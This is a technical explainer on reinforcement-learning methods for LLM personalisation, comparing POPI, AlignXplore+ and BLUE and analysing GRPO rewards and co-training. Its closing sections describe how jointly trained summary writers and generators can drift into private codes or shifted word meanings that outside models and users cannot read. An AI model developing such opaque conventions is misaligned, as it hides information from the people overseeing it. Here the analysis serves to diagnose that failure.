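With separate weights, a developer can freeze the generator by leaving out the generation term. This doesn't work with shared weights, because the inference term changes the parameters that the generator uses. The reward for a given summary would then drift during stage 1. To reproduce POPI's first stage with shared weights, a developer would have to compute the rewards with a frozen copy of the model.

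### One group of four summaries

The table shows one GRPO step at $\beta = 0.1$ with four summaries for the child, all scored on the same preference pair. Summary A describes the child well, B is vaguer, C has no effect on the generator, and D wrongly describes an expert.

| Summary | Margin $\Delta$ | Reward | Advantage | Generator's gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −0.313 | 1.22 | 0.027 |
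| B | 4 | −0.513 | 0.47 | 0.040 |
| C | 0 | −0.693 | −0.20 | 0.050 |
| D | −6 | −1.037 | −1.50 | 0.065 |

For summary A, $\beta\Delta$ is 1, so the generator assigns the child's actual choice a probability of $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and the reward is $\log 0.731 = -0.313$. The four rewards have a mean of −0.639 and a standard deviation of 0.266, so A's advantage is $(-0.313 + 0.639)/0.266 = 1.22$. A's gradient weight is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.731) = 0.027$.

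The advantages that multiply the inference term are much larger than the weights on the generation term, by a factor of about 45 for summary A and 23 for summary D. The ratios between the actual updates are different because they also depend on the gradients of the texts. They depend too on whether the loss sums or averages over tokens, since a response may have several hundred tokens and a summary about fifty.

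The mismatch also depends on $\beta$ and the choice of loss. If $\beta$ falls to 0.01 and the margins stay the same, the generator's weights drop to about 0.005, while the advantages stay between 0.3 and 1.4 in magnitude because GRPO rescales them. With the IPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$, the generator's weights for these margins would range from −10 to 22. A developer who switched from DPO to IPO would therefore unintentionally make the generation term hundreds of times larger for some summaries.

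Joint training needs an explicit weight $\lambda$ to control this:

$$g = g_{\text{inference}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{generation}}.$$

In the exact gradient of the expected reward, $\lambda$ equals 1. Once GRPO has rescaled the advantages, there is no special reason to use 1, so developers have to choose a value, for instance by measuring the size of both gradients on the same data. The choice matters most with shared weights. Common optimisers such as Adam adjust each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients, so with separate weights, multiplying one role's gradient by a constant has little effect on the updates. With shared weights, training adds the two gradients before the optimiser adjusts the step, so the smaller one may have little influence.

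### Misleading summaries push the generator hardest

The generator's weight is 2.4 times as large for summary D as for summary A because DPO gives most weight to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. This is sensible when the model causes the error, but here the error is in the summary. The generator followed D's description of an expert and favoured the technical explanation, and the update trains it to prefer the simple explanation when the summary describes an expert. Enough such updates would teach it to ignore the summary.

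The generator should discount summaries somewhat, because it should not rely completely on an unreliable one. Suppose there are two opposite types of user and the summaries are right for 80% of users. The updates from right and wrong summaries then balance when the generator is 80% confident in the summary, which is the best forecast it can make. If the summaries are right only half the time, as they might be early in training, the updates balance when the generator ignores the summaries. Every summary then gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the inference role gets no training signal.

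This is an argument about the direction of the updates, and I do not want to overstate it.

The closest experimental evidence comes from reasoning tasks, where Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained shared-weight models with both terms. The intermediate text was a chain of reasoning, and the reward was the log-probability of a reference answer. On proofs and open-ended instructions, which have long answers, the chains shrank from 84–474 tokens to 5–34, including about five tokens of formatting. The models then predicted the answers about as well as models trained without reasoning text.

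Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered that the generation term might have overpowered the inference term, but they give no complete explanation. They also found that the untrained model predicted answers better without any reasoning before them. When they first trained the model to predict answers after a chain of reasoning, the chains settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the predictions were still no better than those made without reasoning. On mathematics problems with short answers, the chains shortened at first and then recovered their length.

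The same collapse seems less likely in personalisation, because a preference summary contains information that the generator cannot get anywhere else, whereas the model could work out everything in a chain of reasoning from the question. Shorter text is also weak evidence that the generation term is the cause, since POPI's summaries became much shorter while the generator was frozen.

Using the probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ as the reward, instead of its logarithm, would reduce the extra weight on misleading summaries. The generator's weights for summaries A to D would then be almost equal, at 0.020, 0.024, 0.025 and 0.023. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) derives a related result for the probability of a reference answer. The reward multiplies both terms, so a chain of reasoning that makes the answer unlikely has little effect on how the model learns to answer.

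When the reference answer is long, the probability of producing its several hundred specific tokens is close to zero, and the models in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments learned little or nothing from this reward. A choice between two responses avoids this problem at the start of training, when each option has a probability of around 50%.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

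Suppose a second user has tastes close to the average, so that no summary makes much difference. This user's four rewards follow the same pattern as the child's but are ten times closer together. In the gradient of the stated loss, the differences between this user's summaries count a tenth as much as those between the child's. GRPO divides each group's mean-centered rewards by the group's standard deviation, so both users get advantages of 1.22, 0.47, −0.20 and −1.50.

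Maximising the expected reward is exactly equivalent to minimising the stated loss, as Chen and colleagues say, but the GRPO update is not exactly the gradient of that loss because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. This gives more weight to users whose summaries earn similar rewards and less to users whose rewards vary widely. The standard deviation also comes from the same few samples as the rewards, which further distorts the update within each group.

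The division stops a few users with very large differences from dominating the update, and it keeps the inference role's updates at a similar size when $\beta$ changes. But it can also magnify meaningless differences. If four summaries say almost the same thing in different words, their tiny differences in reward still produce advantages of ordinary size.

*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes some of the normalisation to reduce a bias related to question difficulty. RLOO also leaves out the division. Either method would keep the inference term closer to the stated objective, but developers would have to monitor the size of that term's updates themselves.

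### When a judge scores the response

In the judged form of the objective, the generator writes a response $y$ and the judge's score $R(x, y)$ does not depend on the model's parameters. Both the summary and the response are now random draws, so both need the method for blocked paths. With shared weights, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y}\Big[R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\Big].$$

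The same reward multiplies both parts, which is consistent with the earlier formula. If $V_\theta(z)$ is the average score of the responses the generator writes after reading $z$, then $V_\theta(z)$ replaces $R_\theta(z)$ in that formula, and the second part of the expression above is an estimate of $\nabla V_\theta(z)$.

Passing one final reward unchanged to every role that contributed to it is known here as a broadcast reward. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, describe the standard version for systems of several language-model agents. GRPO turns the final reward of each complete run into one advantage, which then applies to every output in that run, whether or not the agents share weights. (Feng and colleagues propose normalising separately for each agent instead.)

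A broadcast reward gives the summary and the response the same coefficient, which removes the mismatch between advantages near 1 and generator weights near 0.05. But a single score does not show which of the two caused it. If an excellent summary happens to be followed by a poor response, the score is low and training makes both less likely.

Suppose responses written after a good summary score 0.7 on average and responses written after a poor summary score 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores follow a normal distribution and each summary gets one response, the poor summary gets the higher score about 24% of the time. Averaging the scores of four responses per summary reduces this to 8%.

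The pair-based loss has no sampling noise from the generator, which only computes the probabilities of two fixed responses. POPI makes the comparison between the eight summaries in a group fair by scoring them all on the same pair, but the rewards are still noisy because one pair may test only a small part of what a summary says. Averaging over several pairs from the same user would reduce this noise, if the dataset has them.

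### Several responses to each summary

Nested sampling separates the two kinds of credit. The inference role writes $K$ summaries, and the generator writes $M$ responses to each. The average score of the responses to summary $k$, written $\hat{V}_k$, is an estimate of how useful that summary is. If $\bar{R}$ is the average over all $KM$ responses, the score of response $m$ to summary $k$ splits into two parts:

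$$R_{km} - \bar{R} = \underbrace{(\hat{V}_k - \bar{R})}_{\text{credit for the summary}} + \underbrace{(R_{km} - \hat{V}_k)}_{\text{credit for the response}}.$$

Suppose a response scores 0.65 after a good summary. The average score is 0.7 for responses to that summary and 0.6 overall. The summary should get credit of 0.10 because its average is that far above the overall average, and the response should get −0.05 because it is worse than the generator's usual response to that summary. A broadcast reward would reinforce both, since the response scored 0.05 above the overall average.

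Each role therefore has its own natural baseline. A summary's baseline is the average reward across summaries for the same user, and a response's baseline is the average reward across responses to the same summary. Schulman and colleagues' rule allows the response's baseline to depend on the summary because the model writes the summary before the response.

Two existing methods use a simpler baseline for the response. GRPO-MA, by Wang and colleagues, samples several answers for each chain of reasoning, or "thought". It compares thoughts by the average reward of their answers, but each answer with all the answers to the question. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for thoughts made of blended word vectors instead of text.

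A pooled baseline like this still gives the right update on average if training does not also divide by the standard deviation. It adds noise because each answer also gets credit or blame for the thought before it. But an average over all the answers is more stable than an average over two or three, so pooling may work better when $M$ is small and the summaries are of similar quality.

How to divide a fixed number of responses between $K$ thoughts and $M$ answers per thought is less clear. Wang and colleagues show that sampling more thoughts does not make the estimated advantage of any one thought arbitrarily accurate, because the noise from its own answers remains. Sampling more answers per thought reduces this noise in proportion to $1/M$. Their analysis is a first-order approximation that assumes independent samples and a fixed sampling temperature.

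The result concerns the accuracy of each thought's advantage, but the update averages over all the thoughts. For a fixed number of answers, the update is least noisy when each answer has its own thought, assuming that training only subtracts a baseline and that extra thoughts require no extra compute. The calculation changes when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, especially in small groups. With $K = 2$, the two advantages are always 1 and −1, however small the difference between their rewards, so a ranking error reverses the update.

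Zhao and colleagues tested several splits on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a model of three billion parameters.

| Total answers | Thoughts ($K$) | Answers per thought ($M$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 82.27% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 82.59% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 84.46% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 82.49% |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | 84.52% |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 85.15% |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 83.10% |

Four answers per thought did better than two at both of the larger budgets, but with two thoughts, increasing the number of answers per thought from four to eight added almost nothing. Replacing the separate advantages with a single one for each complete output lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on GSM8K and by 2.3 points on MATH, a harder set. These differences are small, and the table reports the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to inflate the results for every setting. The experiments also did not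 test many thoughts with one answer each.

Wang and colleagues found that four thoughts with four answers each matched or slightly outperformed 16 thoughts with one answer each, while using substantially less compute and producing fewer gradient spikes. The reduction in compute depends on thoughts being long and answers short. If a thought has 300 tokens and an answer has 20, the 4 × 4 arrangement requires generating 1,520 tokens and the 16 × 1 arrangement requires 5,120.

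In personalisation, the summary is usually shorter than the response. With a 50-token summary and a 300-token response, sampling four responses for each of four summaries (4 × 4) takes 5,000 tokens, while sampling one response for each of 16 summaries (16 × 1) takes 5,600. Nested sampling therefore saves only 11% of the tokens, and both arrangements need 16 calls to the judge. Its main benefit here would be clearer credit for each role, but none of these experiments measured that for preference summaries.

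A system can reuse one summary for many questions, so training should use each summary to generate responses to several of them. A summary that helps with a question about thermostats may not help with one about volcanoes. If every summary is paired with the same questions, differences in question difficulty cancel out when training compares the summaries. Responses still need a baseline from the same question, because otherwise the generator would get credit for answering an easy one.

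A learned critic, a separate model that predicts the eventual reward from an intermediate result (here the user's signals and the summary), could reduce the number of responses needed. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) gives conditions under which such predictions can reduce noise or replace part of the computation. A critic could score a summary before the generator writes anything, but developers would have to train the critic alongside the two roles and keep it accurate as the generator changes.

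## Training the inference role against a fixed generator

A summary's reward changes whenever the generator changes, so developers often train the inference role first, with the generator's weights fixed. POPI is the clearest example of this two-stage training. Two systems from 2026 also train a summary writer against a separate model that reads its summaries, although that model serves a different purpose in each system.

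### POPI's two stages

In stage 1, Chen and colleagues train the inference role with GRPO, using a frozen copy of the same Llama model to score eight summaries per user. In stage 2, which is optional, they train the generator on summaries from the finished inference role.

Training uses three datasets of simulated users. ELIX varies the user's education level, Review varies whether users prefer positive or negative reviews and short or long ones, and Roleplay gives each user a detailed persona. Each user's signals are four labelled pairs in ELIX and Review, and eight in Roleplay. Each dataset has 20,000 training examples, all from different users, and training runs for 2,500 updates of eight examples each. The inference role writes about 160,000 summaries over these updates but trains on each user only once, so it cannot succeed by memorising individuals.

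The generator is kept fixed mainly so that the summaries also work with other models. If both roles changed together, they could settle on summaries that only the trained generator can interpret. A frozen generator has not been trained to interpret such summaries, so they have to state preferences in language that an ordinary model can already use. When Chen and colleagues alternated the two training stages instead, summaries became about nine times as long and made a frozen generator's answers worse. A fixed generator also keeps the reward for a given summary stable.

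With this training order, a fact about the user that would help only a trained generator earns no reward in stage 1, so the inference role is not trained to include it. Freezing the generator also does not guarantee that the summaries will transfer to other models, because they could still exploit quirks of the frozen one.

### Results on three datasets

The table gives win rates against the base model's unpersonalised answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

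| The generator reads | Generator | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw choices | Frozen | 49.3% ± 4.9 | 53.5% ± 5.4 | 35.3% ± 4.7 |
| Untrained summary | Frozen | 47.4% ± 4.9 | 57.7% ± 5.4 | 39.4% ± 4.8 |
| Trained summary | Frozen | 63.8% ± 4.7 | 81.0% ± 4.3 | 55.4% ± 4.9 |
| Raw choices | Trained | 56.1% ± 4.8 | 89.5% ± 3.4 | 38.7% ± 4.8 |
| Untrained summary | Trained | 40.4% ± 4.8 | 65.2% ± 5.2 | 53.5% ± 4.9 |
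| Trained summary | Trained | 64.0% ± 4.7 | 88.1% ± 3.6 | 70.1% ± 4.5 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals that reflect only the limited number of test comparisons (320 for Review and 400 for each of the others). Chen and colleagues ran each training configuration once, so the margins do not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training with different random seeds.

With a frozen generator, training the inference role raised the win rate by 16 points on ELIX, 23 on Review and 16 on Roleplay. The summaries also shrank from 536 tokens to 53 on ELIX, from 535 to 321 on Review and from 529 to 200 on Roleplay. The raw choices take up about 3,000 tokens on each dataset.

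On ELIX, answers based on the raw choices or an untrained summary were no better than answers with no personalisation. On Roleplay, they were worse. Much of the later improvement on Roleplay therefore came from undoing this harm.

The lower half of the table shows that training the generator does not make up for poor summaries. On ELIX, a generator trained on summaries from an untrained inference role won 40% of its comparisons, while one otherwise trained the same way on POPI's summaries won 64%. A generator trained on the raw choices did about as well as the full method on Review but much worse on Roleplay.

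LoRe, which represents each user as a learned vector, was the strongest competitor on Roleplay. It reached 65.3%, and its interval overlaps with that of the full method, but it did much worse on the other two datasets.

### Shorter summaries or better ones

Chen and colleagues tested whether short summaries help simply because they distract the generator less. They instructed the untrained model to write short summaries in POPI's format. These averaged 79 tokens on ELIX and won 47.5% of comparisons, almost exactly the same as the long ones, so brevity alone does not explain the gain.

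Examples suggest that training made the summaries more accurate and more specific to the user. For the child in the thermostat example, the untrained model wrote that the user preferred formal, structured language and disliked an informal tone, the opposite of what the trained model wrote. For a user who wanted positive reviews, the untrained model listed qualities of good reviews in general, such as engaging language and emotional resonance, while the trained model specified a positive tone.

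The ELIX summaries also reuse phrases. Those for the child and the middle-school user share several lines, as do those for the college student and the expert. This makes sense because the dataset has only five kinds of user. The inference role mainly has to recognise the right kind and describe it in words that the generator responds to, which is easier than describing a real person.

### Sensitivity to the settings

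Chen and colleagues tested five combinations of $\beta$ and the KL weight $\alpha$ on ELIX. These are the results with a frozen generator.

| $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Summary length (tokens) | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 $\beta$ | 119 | 68.4% | 59.9% ± 4.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 $\beta$ | 146 | 70.4% | 63.0% ± 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 $\beta$ | 53 | 71.5% | 63.8% ± 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 $\beta$ | 198 | 71.7% | 56.8% ± 4.8 |
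| 0.01 | 0.005 $\beta$ | 132 | 69.1% | 63.6% ± 4.7 |

All five settings beat the base model, so the improvement does not depend on choosing one particular setting. The main results use the setting with the highest win rate and the shortest summaries of the five, so they make the method look somewhat better than the other settings would.

Summary length varies more than quality and follows no clear pattern. Halving the KL weight made the summaries almost four times as long, but raising it also made them longer. Chen and colleagues suggest that summaries shrink because only useful content earns a reward, while the KL penalty discourages free-form departures from the untrained model. If the penalty were causing the compression, summaries should get steadily shorter as it increases, but they don't. Some of this variation could be chance, since each setting was run only once.

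Tying $\alpha$ to $\beta$ may also have an unintended effect. Chen and colleagues tie them to keep the penalty in proportion to the rewards, but standard GRPO already removes the scale of the rewards. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 would then leave the advantages about the same size but make the penalty ten times weaker. The first three rows would therefore differ in the strength of the KL penalty as well as in $\beta$.

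Another variant let the inference role read the upcoming question before writing the summary. The win rate rose from 63.8% to 66.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The summaries were twice as long, and the system would have to write a new one for every question. A single summary per user seems to be enough, at least for ELIX.

### Transfer to other generators

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues gave the learned summaries to eight generators that took no part in training: two Mistral models, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.2 models with 1, 11 and 90 billion parameters. Each generator's answers with the summaries were compared with its own answers without personalisation. The table shows the average win rates.

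| The generator reads | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw choices | 63.1% | 62.9% | 43.0% |
| Untrained summary | 55.8% | 54.3% | 47.6% |
| Trained summary | 70.8% | 79.9% | 52.6% |

On Review, the trained model's summaries gave the best result with every generator. On ELIX, summaries from the trained three-billion-parameter model also beat those from a 90-billion-parameter model not trained for this task, which averaged 64.0%. Rewording the generators' instructions changed the ELIX average by only about one point.

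On ELIX, the trained summaries' average advantage over raw choices depends heavily on the smallest generator. With raw choices in its prompt, the one-billion-parameter Llama won only 27% of its comparisons, perhaps because 3,000 tokens of examples were too much for it. Without this model, the advantage falls from 7.7 points to 3.7. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better with the raw choices, although the intervals overlap. For a capable generator, the summary's main benefit on ELIX may be a similar result with about one-sixtieth of the text.

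### Why Roleplay transfers poorly

On Roleplay, the average is 52.6%, but results range from 38% with Claude 4 Sonnet as the generator to 63% with DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result to the user signals. Eight choices on scattered topics often have little to do with the parts of the persona that matter for the next question, and they are too few to tell all of Roleplay's personas apart.

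When the signals contain little information about the user, different summaries earn similar rewards, and the KL penalty pulls them back towards what the untrained model would write. In one example, the user is a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who cares about sustainability and likes structured, detailed information. The trained model's summary contains nothing about the engineer and is instead a first-person statement that an assistant can answer questions about health, technology and travel.

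Poor signals may not be the whole explanation, though. Mistral Small won 67% of its comparisons with the raw choices, 69% with the untrained summary, and only 48% with the trained summary. For Mistral Large, the figures were 70%, 66% and 58%. Unless the examples improved these models' answers in some general way, the eight choices contained usable information, and stage 1 removed it.

Training against a frozen generator may explain this. The small Llama model that scored the summaries did worse when given the raw Roleplay choices than when given nothing, so summaries may have earned no reward for including information that Mistral could use.

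### What the first stage can discard

AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, shows this drawback more clearly. Its user signals include demographic details, the user's own posts and preference pairs. Chen and colleagues trained on 92,000 examples and tested on four splits. Three of these, DEMO, PAIR and UGC, each isolate one type of signal, and the fourth is called Arbitrary. AlignX provides no personas for a judge to use, so the results are accuracies on labelled pairs.

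| Split | Generator trained on raw signals | Full two-stage POPI | Tokens, raw | Tokens, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 74.6% ± 1.4 | 71.1% ± 1.5 | 1,403 | 152 |
| DEMO | 92.5% ± 0.9 | 90.4% ± 1.0 | 105 | 188 |
| PAIR | 56.0% ± 1.6 | 52.5% ± 1.6 | 1,501 | 128 |
| UGC | 57.4% ± 1.6 | 54.5% ± 1.6 | 1,048 | 135 |

The generator trained on raw signals is 2 to 3.5 points more accurate on every split. The full POPI method was more accurate on ELIX, Review and Roleplay, so the loss of accuracy does not appear everywhere.

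Chen and colleagues suggest that stage 1 may discard information that the base generator cannot use but a trained one could. A simpler possibility is that any summary loses information, however the model learned to write it. On DEMO, the summary gives lower accuracy even though it is longer than the signals it summarises, so brevity is not the cause there.

A second experiment on AlignX helps separate these explanations. Here the inference role read a profile of 90 hand-designed preference dimensions instead of the original signals. On the Arbitrary split, stage 1 raised the frozen generator's accuracy from 52.7% with untrained summaries to 56.6%. After generator training, the untrained summaries scored slightly higher than POPI's (70.6% versus 69.5%). On the other three splits, the two scored almost the same after generator training.

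In this case, the inference role's gains from stage 1 did not help a trained generator at all. This supports the view that stage 1 tailors summaries to the abilities of the base generator. But even with summaries from the untrained inference role, the trained generator scored almost 4 points below the 74.4% reached by a generator trained on the full profile, so summarising itself also lowers the score.

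### Two systems with other kinds of reader

Liu and colleagues use a similar approach in their model AlignXplore+, as do Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) in their system BLUE, described in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*.

| | POPI | AlignXplore+ | BLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
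| Training before reinforcement learning | None | Supervised, on 540,000 examples | None |
| Scores the summary | Frozen copy of the same model | Separate language model | Frozen embedding model, and the summary writer itself |
| Reward | Shift in likelihood towards the chosen response | Probability given to the user's actual choice | Closeness to the next item, and a correct guess of that item |
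| Optional later stage | Trains the generator | None | Trains the embedding model |

#### AlignXplore+

AlignXplore+ first learns from synthetic summaries. A larger model reads a user's history and several of that user's later decisions, with the actual choices hidden, and writes a summary for each decision. The pipeline discards summaries that fail to predict the choice and merges the rest into one. Reinforcement learning then rewards a new summary $P$ with the probability that a downstream model $M$ gives to the item the user chose:

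$$r(P) = p_M(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid P, c),$$

where $c$ is the context of the choice. Only the summary writer changes. This reward measures whether the summary helps a model predict a choice, which is not the same as helping it write a better answer. Compared with summaries from Qwen3-8B before this training, those from AlignXplore+ raised accuracy at choosing between AlignX responses from 62.7% to 75.0%. On HiCUPID, the only one of the nine benchmarks that scores written responses, the result rose from 60.1 to 62.4.

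Liu and colleagues also compared the full method with supervised training alone. Reinforcement learning added 10 points on AlignX but only 1 to 2 points, on average, on the other groups of choice tasks. The data may explain part of this difference, since AlignX supplied 63% of the examples for reinforcement learning and less than 2% of those for supervised training. Without supervised training, the reward did not rise steadily and accuracy on AlignX reached only 64.7%. POPI's reward on Review rose steadily without supervised training first, so the need for it probably depends on the task and the data.

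AlignXplore+ can also update an old summary as new choices arrive. In training, it writes four initial summaries, picks one at random and writes four updates of it. An initial summary's reward includes a term for how well these updates do:

$$R(P_i) = r(P_i) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} r(P'_j).$$

The discount $\gamma$ sets how much the updates $P'_j$ count. Removing the update term lowered average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.6 points in tests with updated summaries. As written, the formula adds the same amount to the rewards of all four initial summaries, because all the updates come from just one of them. Subtracting the group's mean reward would cancel this amount. The benefit must therefore come from an implementation detail that the formula omits, such as crediting only the summary that the updates came from, or from random variation between runs.

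The summaries transferred to other models. When GPT-OSS-20B read them, it chose the preferred AlignX response 69.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for summaries from the untrained Qwen3-8B. But training directly on raw signals again gave higher accuracy on the tasks closest to that training. A model fine-tuned to predict choices from the raw history was more accurate than using the summaries on all three recommendation benchmarks, for example by 82% to 71% on news articles. It did much worse on HiCUPID, a different kind of task, where it scored 47 against 62 with the summaries.

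#### BLUE

BLUE's main reader is an embedding model, which turns text into a vector. The reward is high when the vector for a user's profile is closer to the vector for the next item the user bought than to the vectors for other items. Tan and colleagues trained the profile writer on clothing purchases and tested it in five domains by having the embedding model rank the true next item among 99 random ones. The table shows how often the true item ranks in the top ten when the model reads both the profile and the user's ten most recent interactions. A random ranking would put it there 10% of the time.

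| Domain | Untrained profile, frozen embeddings | BLUE, frozen embeddings | Untrained profile, trained embeddings | BLUE, trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 25.5% | 30.6% | 36.5% | 40.6% |
| Books | 44.2% | 51.6% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Electronics | 23.7% | 26.7% | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| Sports | 34.5% | 37.6% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| Google Reviews | 38.7% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 48.4% |

BLUE's profiles help in every domain, but their average advantage falls from 4.7 points to 2.3 once the embedding model is also trained. The AlignX result was similar, except that the advantage disappeared altogether. On ELIX, by contrast, POPI's summaries kept their full advantage after generator training. How much of the first stage's benefit remains after the second therefore varies with the data and the reader.

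The second part of BLUE's reward comes from the profile writer itself, which reads its own profile and earns a reward if it picks the user's next purchase from a list. The writer's weights change with every update, so the same profile can earn a different reward later in training. This drift occurs when the same weights are used both to write the summary and to read it.

Tan and colleagues removed each part of the reward in turn. Without the self-scored part, retrieval barely changed, but a larger Gemma model that read the profiles became 3 to 5 points less accurate at picking the next purchase. Without the embedding part, retrieval fell to roughly the level of an untrained profile. The self-scored reward thus produced profiles that another language model could use, even though the model scoring them changed during training. But the full BLUE system combined this reward with a fixed one,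 and Tan and colleagues did not compare it with the same multiple-choice reward scored by a frozen copy of the model, so the effect of the scoring model's changes remains unmeasured.

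## Training both roles together or in alternation

Co-training updates the generator in the same run as the inference role. Developers can update both after every batch or alternate between them. In alternation, the inference role trains for a while against the current generator, then the generator trains on the new summaries, and the cycle repeats. The first cycle is the same as two-stage training, but from the second cycle on, the model that scores the summaries has already learned from earlier ones.

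Co-training might recover the information that the first stage seemed to discard on AlignX. A generator that keeps learning could start to use that information, and training would then favor inferred preferences that include it.

### A reward that moves during training

The generator's parameters are part of the summary's reward. At update $t$, a summary $z$ earns

$$R_t(z) = \log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta(z; \theta_t)\big),$$

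so the same words, written for the same user and scored on the same preference pair, can earn one reward early in training and a different one later. A rising reward may mean that the summaries have improved, that the generator has improved, or that each has adapted to the other.

Developers can separate these explanations by saving both models before and after a training cycle and scoring every combination. The average rewards below are invented.

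| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Old summaries | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| New summaries | −0.66 | −0.45 |

The training log would contain only the improvement from −0.60 to −0.45. The other two scores show that the new summaries are worse for the old generator and better for the new one. Some of the improvement therefore depends on using the new summaries and the new generator together.

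A moving reward also makes it harder to keep a learned critic's baseline accurate. If the critic still predicts an average reward of −0.6 after the true average has risen to −0.5, every summary gets an extra advantage of 0.1, including the poor ones. GRPO avoids this problem because it compares summaries that the same generator scored at the same moment, so a general rise in rewards cancels out.

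Both roles are trained to reduce the same loss, so their objectives do not conflict. If each step were exact, alternating between them could never increase that loss. However, many combinations of summaries and generators reach the same low loss, and only some of them use language that anyone besides the model can understand.

### How a private convention forms

Suppose a developer replaces every summary $z$ with a coded version $T(z)$, using a different code for each summary, and trains a generator to read the code:

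$$\pi_{\theta'}(y \mid x, T(z)) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

The generator's answers are the same as before, and so is the preference loss. Nothing in that loss favours plain English over the code.

Such a code can develop from a chance correlation, without anyone designing it. Suppose half the users are children who always choose the simple explanation and half are experts who always choose the technical one. The summaries are too vague to distinguish the two groups, but each opens with either "Tone:" or "Style:". By chance, "Tone:" opens 60% of the children's summaries and 40% of the experts'.

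1. The generator trains on these summaries. It learns that "Tone:" goes with the simple explanation 60% of the time, and favours that explanation accordingly.
2. The inference role trains against the updated generator. For a child, a summary that opens with "Tone:" now earns a reward of $\log 0.6$, while one that opens with "Style:" earns $\log 0.4$. Training makes "Tone:" more common for children and, by the same reasoning, "Style:" more common for experts.
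3. The generator trains on the new summaries, in which the opening word is a more reliable clue, and relies on it more heavily.
4. The stronger reliance widens the gap in reward, and the cycle continues.

The table follows this process, with the generator fully adapted to the summaries in each row.

| Children's summaries that open with "Tone:" | Reward gap between the two openings | Loss with the co-trained generator | Loss with the original generator |
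|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.056 | 0.693 |

By the last row, the co-trained generator can identify the user almost perfectly from the summary, but neither the original generator nor a user reading it could get any information from it. If the generator had stayed frozen, the reward gap would have remained at zero and the process could not have started.

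GRPO rescales rewards, so a reward gap of 0.41 can produce advantages as large as a gap of 4.60. This can speed up the early training steps.

Plain language has an advantage in real summaries because an instruction-tuned model already responds to phrases such as "use simple definitions". An accurate description therefore earns a reward from the first update. A private convention is more likely to add to the description than to replace it at once. It would help most where a preference is hard to put into words, or where the generator is too small to follow ordinary instructions well.

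A convention can also consist of ordinary words whose meaning has shifted. If the inference role keeps writing "technical" for users who want only slightly more detail, the co-trained generator will learn to interpret the word that way. The summary still looks readable, but another model would interpret "technical" in its usual sense and produce something much too difficult. A user who edited the summary would also get unexpected results.

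POPI's KL penalty favours plain language, because the untrained model would rarely write in code, but the penalty is weak. In the main ELIX experiments, $\beta$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.00002. If the summaries were on average 1,000 nats more probable under the trained model than under the untrained one, the penalty would add only 0.02 to the objective, while the starting loss is 0.693. The penalty also doesn't directly limit length, since extra text adds nothing to it if the untrained model would have continued in the same way.

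### POPI's test of alternating training

Chen and colleagues used ELIX to compare two-stage training with a simple form of alternation, which repeated the two stages over several rounds with no added constraint on how the roles adapted to each other. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for both roles, a smaller model than in their main experiments. The roles had separate weights, so each could affect the other only through the summaries and the rewards.

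| Training | Generator that reads the summary | Summary length (tokens) | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Trained | 223 | 80.2% ± 1.3 | 58.1% ± 4.8 |
| Alternating | Trained | 2,048 | 79.4% ± 1.3 | 54.6% ± 4.9 |
| Two-stage | Original | 223 | 69.4% ± 1.5 | 52.5% ± 4.9 |
| Alternating | Original | 2,048 | 57.8% ± 1.6 | 17.0% ± 3.7 |

With the trained generators, the two methods performed about equally well. The differences of 0.8 points in accuracy and 3.4 points in win rate are within the margins of error. Alternation had no measurable benefit, and the summaries became about nine times as long.

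The summaries from alternating training worked much worse with the original generator. When it used them, its answers won only 17% of comparisons against answers from the same model with no information about the user. A developer who tested only the co-trained pair would have missed this failure.

#### Did the summaries reach a length limit?

The summaries averaged 2,047.95 tokens, which strongly suggests that the software cut them off at 2,048. Chen and colleagues do not state a limit, but 2,048 is a common choice. If this was the limit, at least 95% of the summaries must have reached it, because the average is only 0.05 tokens below 2,048 and each shorter summary would be at least one token below it.

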